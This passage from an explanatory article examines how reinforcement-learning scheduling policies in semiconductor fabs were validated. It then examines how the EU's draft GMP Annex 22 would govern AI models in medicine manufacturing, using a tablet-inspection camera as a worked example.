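The study uses 31 scenarios from a real fab, 21 for training and 10 for testing. They differ in the lots in progress and in how the fab was operating, so the production mix probably varied somewhat. But the researchers did not hold out any product or deliberately change the mix, and all the data come from about one month of production.

They write that their split maximises the time between training and test scenarios, but the test scenarios are numbers 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30. If the numbers are in chronological order, every test scenario lies between two training scenarios, perhaps only a day away from each. Since lots can stay in a fab for weeks, neighbouring scenarios would contain many of the same lots. The split would then test whether a policy can handle another day in a month it has trained on, which is easier than handling next year's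 orders.

The inputs to the policy in the STMicroelectronics study include one for each known product category, so a new product that fits none of these categories would have no input of its own. This could cause a problem that Infineon's policy avoids. The STMicroelectronics policy might still choose sensibly based on processing time and other features, but the study doesn't test this.

A fab that automatically retrains a policy on a new product mix should simulate each new version before using it, because further training can make the policy worse. When Yeganeh and co-workers tested one policy at several points in its training, its throughput gain was 17.3% after 43,000 steps, 12.6% after 52,000 and 17.9% after 100,000. The error that training minimises was a poor predictor of which version performed best. In *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025),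 a policy trained on SMT2020 improved for 30 to 40 rounds and then declined towards its starting performance.

### What has run in a plant

The Infineon and STMicroelectronics studies both ran their policies in detailed simulators based on industrial data, not in real fabs. Stöckermann and colleagues call for carefully planned validation before anyone uses such a policy in production.

The chip maker Micron has used reinforcement learning in its fabs in a more limited role. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company minds.ai that adjusts an existing dispatching rule. The rule scores each waiting lot by several weighted factors, and the system changes the weights for each machine. It trained on nearly two months of fab data, with the last two weeks kept for evaluation. At first it only suggested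 changes. Engineers then decided shift by shift whether to follow them, and eventually the system ran on its own. If it brings no improvement, the fab returns to the engineers' settings.

Sood and colleagues, who work for minds.ai and Micron, report that bottleneck machines produced more wafers with "virtually no downsides". Their chart can't support the claim about downsides, because it shows zero both for shifts without improvement and for shifts where the system did harm. They also don't explain how they estimated what the same shift would have produced with the engineers' settings.

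Micron's system still needs monitoring and retraining as the fab changes. Applied Materials, which sells scheduling software to fabs, lists similar requirements in *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025). These requirements include tests on unseen scenarios, detection of distribution shift, and settings that operators can adjust when machines fail or the product mix changes. The paper gives no performance figures.

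A fab could get better evidence by switching between the learned settings and the engineers' settings in random order and comparing output and tardiness. Single shifts would be too short, because lots left waiting under one policy may become late only after the fab has switched to the other. Periods of several weeks would be more informative, but the test would then take many months, and the load would change during that time.

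## The draft European rule on AI in medicine manufacturing

Unlike a chip maker, a medicine manufacturer has to satisfy inspectors as well as itself that it has enough evidence to run a new model. In the European Union, those inspectors work from a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines of consistent quality. The guide's 2011 annex on computerised systems does not cover models that learn from data, but a proposed Annex 22 on artificial intelligence would. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators from outside the EU.

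The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting in June give early 2027. The later date is compatible with EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), under which the inspectors should send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Manufacturers who want to prepare therefore have only the wording of July 2025.

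That wording may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop that EMA held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to find out whether safeguards could make it acceptable to use the kinds of model that the draft rules out. Experts presented on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their views in a closed session on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations as leads for all six topics, so much of the prepared evidence came from people with an interest in a looser rule. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report.

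### Only static models for critical tasks

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to critical uses of trained models, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, manufacturers should use only models that are both static, with parameters that stay fixed, and deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. This excludes models that "continuously and automatically learn" during use. The annex also rules out generative AI for critical tasks.

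Under the draft, a manufacturer can retrain a static model, treat the result as a new version and start using it after the necessary checks. The wafer model that corrected itself after every measurement would not qualify, because its predictions change without anyone's approval. A program that retrained a model every few days and installed the new version automatically probably would not qualify either, even though the model is static between updates.

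Some models are hard to classify, such as the pretrained table model from the wafer section. Its parameters are fixed, so it fits the glossary's definition of a static model. But engineers adapt it by giving it newer wafers as examples, and the draft excludes models that adapt during use "by incorporating new data". Keeping the set of examples constant and treating each new set as a new version of the model would presumably remove the ambiguity.

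### What the plant must know before it starts

Suppose a plant wants to replace human inspectors with a camera that rejects round white tablets with a chip, crack, spot or missing imprint. Under the draft, the plant should first describe all the inputs the camera's AI model will receive, including rare ones. The description might cover the tablet's size, colour and gloss, its position on the belt, the brightness of the lamps and the amount of dust on the lens. An expert on the process has to take responsibility for the description, and the plant should approve it before acceptance testing begins.

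Where it makes sense, the plant should also divide the inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, product, or type and severity of defect. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, gives an example. A medicine company used a model to propose a risk rating for each reported production problem. Its quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. A review by site later found that the model had rated all of one site's problems as low or medium risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words from the training data, such as "sterile", the model gave a low score, and some of the problems should have been rated high risk. The company now requires an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

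The camera must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant needs to know how many defective tablets its inspectors catch. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this. It is also unclear how to apply the requirement when the new system changes the process too much for a direct comparison, as ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, noted in its comments.

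Every subgroup needs enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft sets no number. If the inspectors catch 95% of chipped tablets, the camera would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. But a camera that misses only 2% would catch all 59 just 30% of the time. With 300 chipped tablets and up to eight misses allowed, the same camera would pass about 85% of the time. The plant would then need another 300 tablets with each of the other three defects.

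The test tablets have to be different from those used to develop the model, unless their features are independent. A new photograph of a chipped tablet from the training set would normally not count as new test data. The draft also asks for access controls and a record of how often each set of test data has been used. Developers who have seen the test data should not train the same model unless they work alongside a colleague who has not seen it. These measures guard against developers repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same test, which is a common way of getting flattering results.

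### Letting the model give no answer

The draft suggests that a model might mark an item "undecided" when its confidence is very low. On the tablet line, undecided tablets could go to a human inspector. If the line checks 100,000 tablets an hour, inspectors have 100 an hour to look at when 0.1% are undecided, but 3,000 when the share rises to 3%, which may be more than they can handle. A sudden rise is also a useful warning that something has changed, and it can be detected without labelled data.

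However, the confidence threshold is not dependable. Drapeau considers it a meaningful control for a classifier calibrated on a defined distribution, but a new tablet may fall outside that distribution. In the gas sensor experiment described at the start, most models' confidence stopped reliably indicating whether they were right as the sensors aged. A camera system could likewise misclassify an oval tablet with high confidence. The plant therefore has to monitor the inputs as well, and the draft calls for it to define measures of drift for this purpose.

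### New lamps, then a new tablet

Before the camera goes into operation, the plant should put the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. From then on, it documents every change, assesses whether the model needs retesting, and has to fully justify any decision not to retest. The draft explicitly covers changes to physical objects that the model uses as input, in this case the tablets. Changes to the lamps are also covered because the lamps are part of the system.

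| | New lamps | A new oval tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Lamp type, date, brightness and colour before and after | Shape, size, imprint, likely defects and expected share of production |
| Assess | Whether images are still within the approved range, and whether the model's answers change | Which parts of the approved description and tests no longer apply |
| Retest | Yes, unless the plant can justify skipping it | Almost certainly, with defective oval tablets |
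| If the plant retrains the model | Test the new version under the new lamps | Test the new version on round and oval tablets |

A good assessment of the new lamps could be quick. Under the draft, manufacturers should keep physical test objects where relevant, so the plant can photograph the same tablets under the old and new lamps and compare the model's results. If only the brightness changed, a technician may be able to dim the new lamps until the images match. This leaves the tested model unchanged, much like correcting a recalibrated thermometer's readings before they reach a model. A high score under the old lamps would not justify skipping the comparison, since BMW's camera model performed almost perfectly on the line but far worse under varied conditions.

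Lamps also fade gradually, so the change has no specific date, as a replacement would. The draft covers this through performance monitoring and gives deteriorating lighting as its example. The plant could run a few tablets with known defects past the camera at the start of every shift. It could also track the average brightness of the images, which would reveal fading earlier but would not show whether the camera has started to miss defects.

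Other plants will have to decide what counts as a change. In European Pharmaceutical Review, Adam Cross of the software vendor Octave argues that replacing a sensor, a bearing or another part may alter a model's inputs and needs a formal evaluation. He also argues that manufacturers need software that connects all these maintenance records, which is in a software vendor's commercial interest. But the need for evaluation follows from the draft's wording, since a replaced sensor is a change to the system. It also fits the milling machine and wafer cases, in which ageing and servicing altered the data although the product stayed the same.

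The oval tablet is a bigger change because it lies outside the approved description. The plant has to revise the description, add a subgroup for oval tablets, set acceptance criteria for it and measure how well human inspectors do on them. An overall score could hide poor performance on the oval tablets. Suppose 90% of the defective test tablets are round, and the camera catches 98% of those but only 70% of the oval ones. Its overall rate is 95.2%, which would pass a limit of 95%. As with the sedans and convertibles, the rate would fall if the share of oval tablets grew.

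Defective oval tablets will be scarce at first. The draft advises against generated test data but does not restrict generated training images. The plant could therefore train the model on renderings, as BMW's researchers did, and save its real defects for the test. Until the model has been tested, human inspectors can check the oval tablets. If they use the model's results as an aid, the plant may test the model less thoroughly, but it must monitor the inspectors' training and consistency and keep records of their reviews. In critical cases, the inspectors may have to check every output.

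Retraining one model on both shapes could make it worse at round tablets, so the plant would have to repeat the round-tablet tests too. If the plant uses a separate model for oval tablets, the round-tablet model stays unchanged, and the plant only has to test the new model and the software that chooses between them. The draft therefore gives manufacturers a reason to prefer several small models to one large one.

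### Two hundred and twenty versions

The draft's requirements for changes to a model would make frequent retraining difficult. Merck's researchers recommended retraining their model of chemical batches every five batches. If they trained the first model on the first 100 of their 1,200 batches, the other 1,100 would lead to 220 new versions, one every nine to twelve days. Each version is a change to the model, so somebody would have to document it and assess whether to retest. Retraining every 100 batches would produce only 11 versions.

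Merck's mixture is for chipmaking, so Annex 22 would not apply to its model. The annex might not apply to a similar model in a medicine plant either. Merck's model helps planners choose raw materials, and the laboratory still measures every finished batch, so a manufacturer could argue that such a model affects quality only indirectly. ISPE complains that the draft does not define "direct impact".

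If the rule did apply, the assessments might be manageable, because 220 of them at one working day each would take about one person-year, spread over several years of production. The shortage of independent test data is a much harder problem, because only five new batches arrive between versions. If the plant kept the latest 30 batches out of training to test each version, the newest training data would always be about two months old. After a supplier moved production, the model would learn nothing from the new material for those two months, so frequent retraining would lose most of its benefit. Testing on older batches would avoid the wait, but those batches were made with the old material.

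A manufacturer could validate the retraining procedure instead of every version. It would replay several years of records, retrain the model every five batches and count how often a new version failed to meet the acceptance criteria. In production, software would compare each new version with the old one on fixed reference batches, and an employee would approve it if the differences were within set limits. The draft has no provision for approving a procedure like this. The manufacturer could use the replay to justify not retesting each version, but an inspector might not accept that.

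### Frozen models or a rule based on risk

The main argument for frozen models is that test results remain relevant only if the model in use is the one that the plant tested. Drapeau describes validation as a claim that past evidence still applies because the system remains sufficiently similar, and says change control exists to detect when it no longer is. Each time a model updates itself, that claim becomes weaker. Updates can also make a model less effective. Further training temporarily worsened one STMicroelectronics scheduling policy, and a monitoring model that keeps adapting to a worn machine can learn to treat the wear as normal.

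A model's performance can still change after its parameters are frozen. The fixed wafer models, for example, became far less accurate after the measured dimension jumped. The draft relies on monitoring, which can detect such a failure but cannot repair it. While the manufacturer prepares and tests a new version, it has to return to the old process or stop production.

ISPE wants the annex to allow models that keep learning, including in critical uses, provided that manufacturers evaluate them rigorously and justify them according to risk. It argues that a rule allowing only static models would hold back innovation, and that sorting uses into critical and non-critical is too crude because risk comes in degrees. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many other commenters also opposed banning whole technologies. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, told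 O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would decide whether to focus less on the type of model and more on its impact and how to reduce the risks.

ISPE's objection is reasonable because the draft applies the same ban to very different systems. A model that adjusts a learned offset within narrow limits, and whose predictions a laboratory checks every day, is much less dangerous than a network that changes all its parameters without any checks. But in its comments, ISPE calls only for "levels of control" based on risk management and does not explain what evidence should replace the test of a fixed version. EMA put that question to the workshop, asking how manufacturers should validate adaptive models and whether there are critical decisions for which no safeguard would be enough.

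Much of the public debate is about generative AI, and its answers do not always apply to other kinds of AI. Drapeau notes that medicine makers already control variable processes, including human work, and argues that a qualified person must remain responsible for the final decision. That may work for a report that someone has time to read, but nobody can review 100,000 tablets an hour.

For models that learn from sensors and cameras, a better dividing line might be how soon the plant finds out that an update was bad. In a plant that measures every batch before release, a bad update would show up within a few batches, and the laboratory would still catch the batches that failed. A camera that inspects tablets gets no such feedback, so if an update makes it accept chipped tablets, nobody will know unless someone reinspects a sample of the accepted tablets. The case for allowing a model to keep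 learning is therefore much stronger when every batch is measured than it is for the camera.
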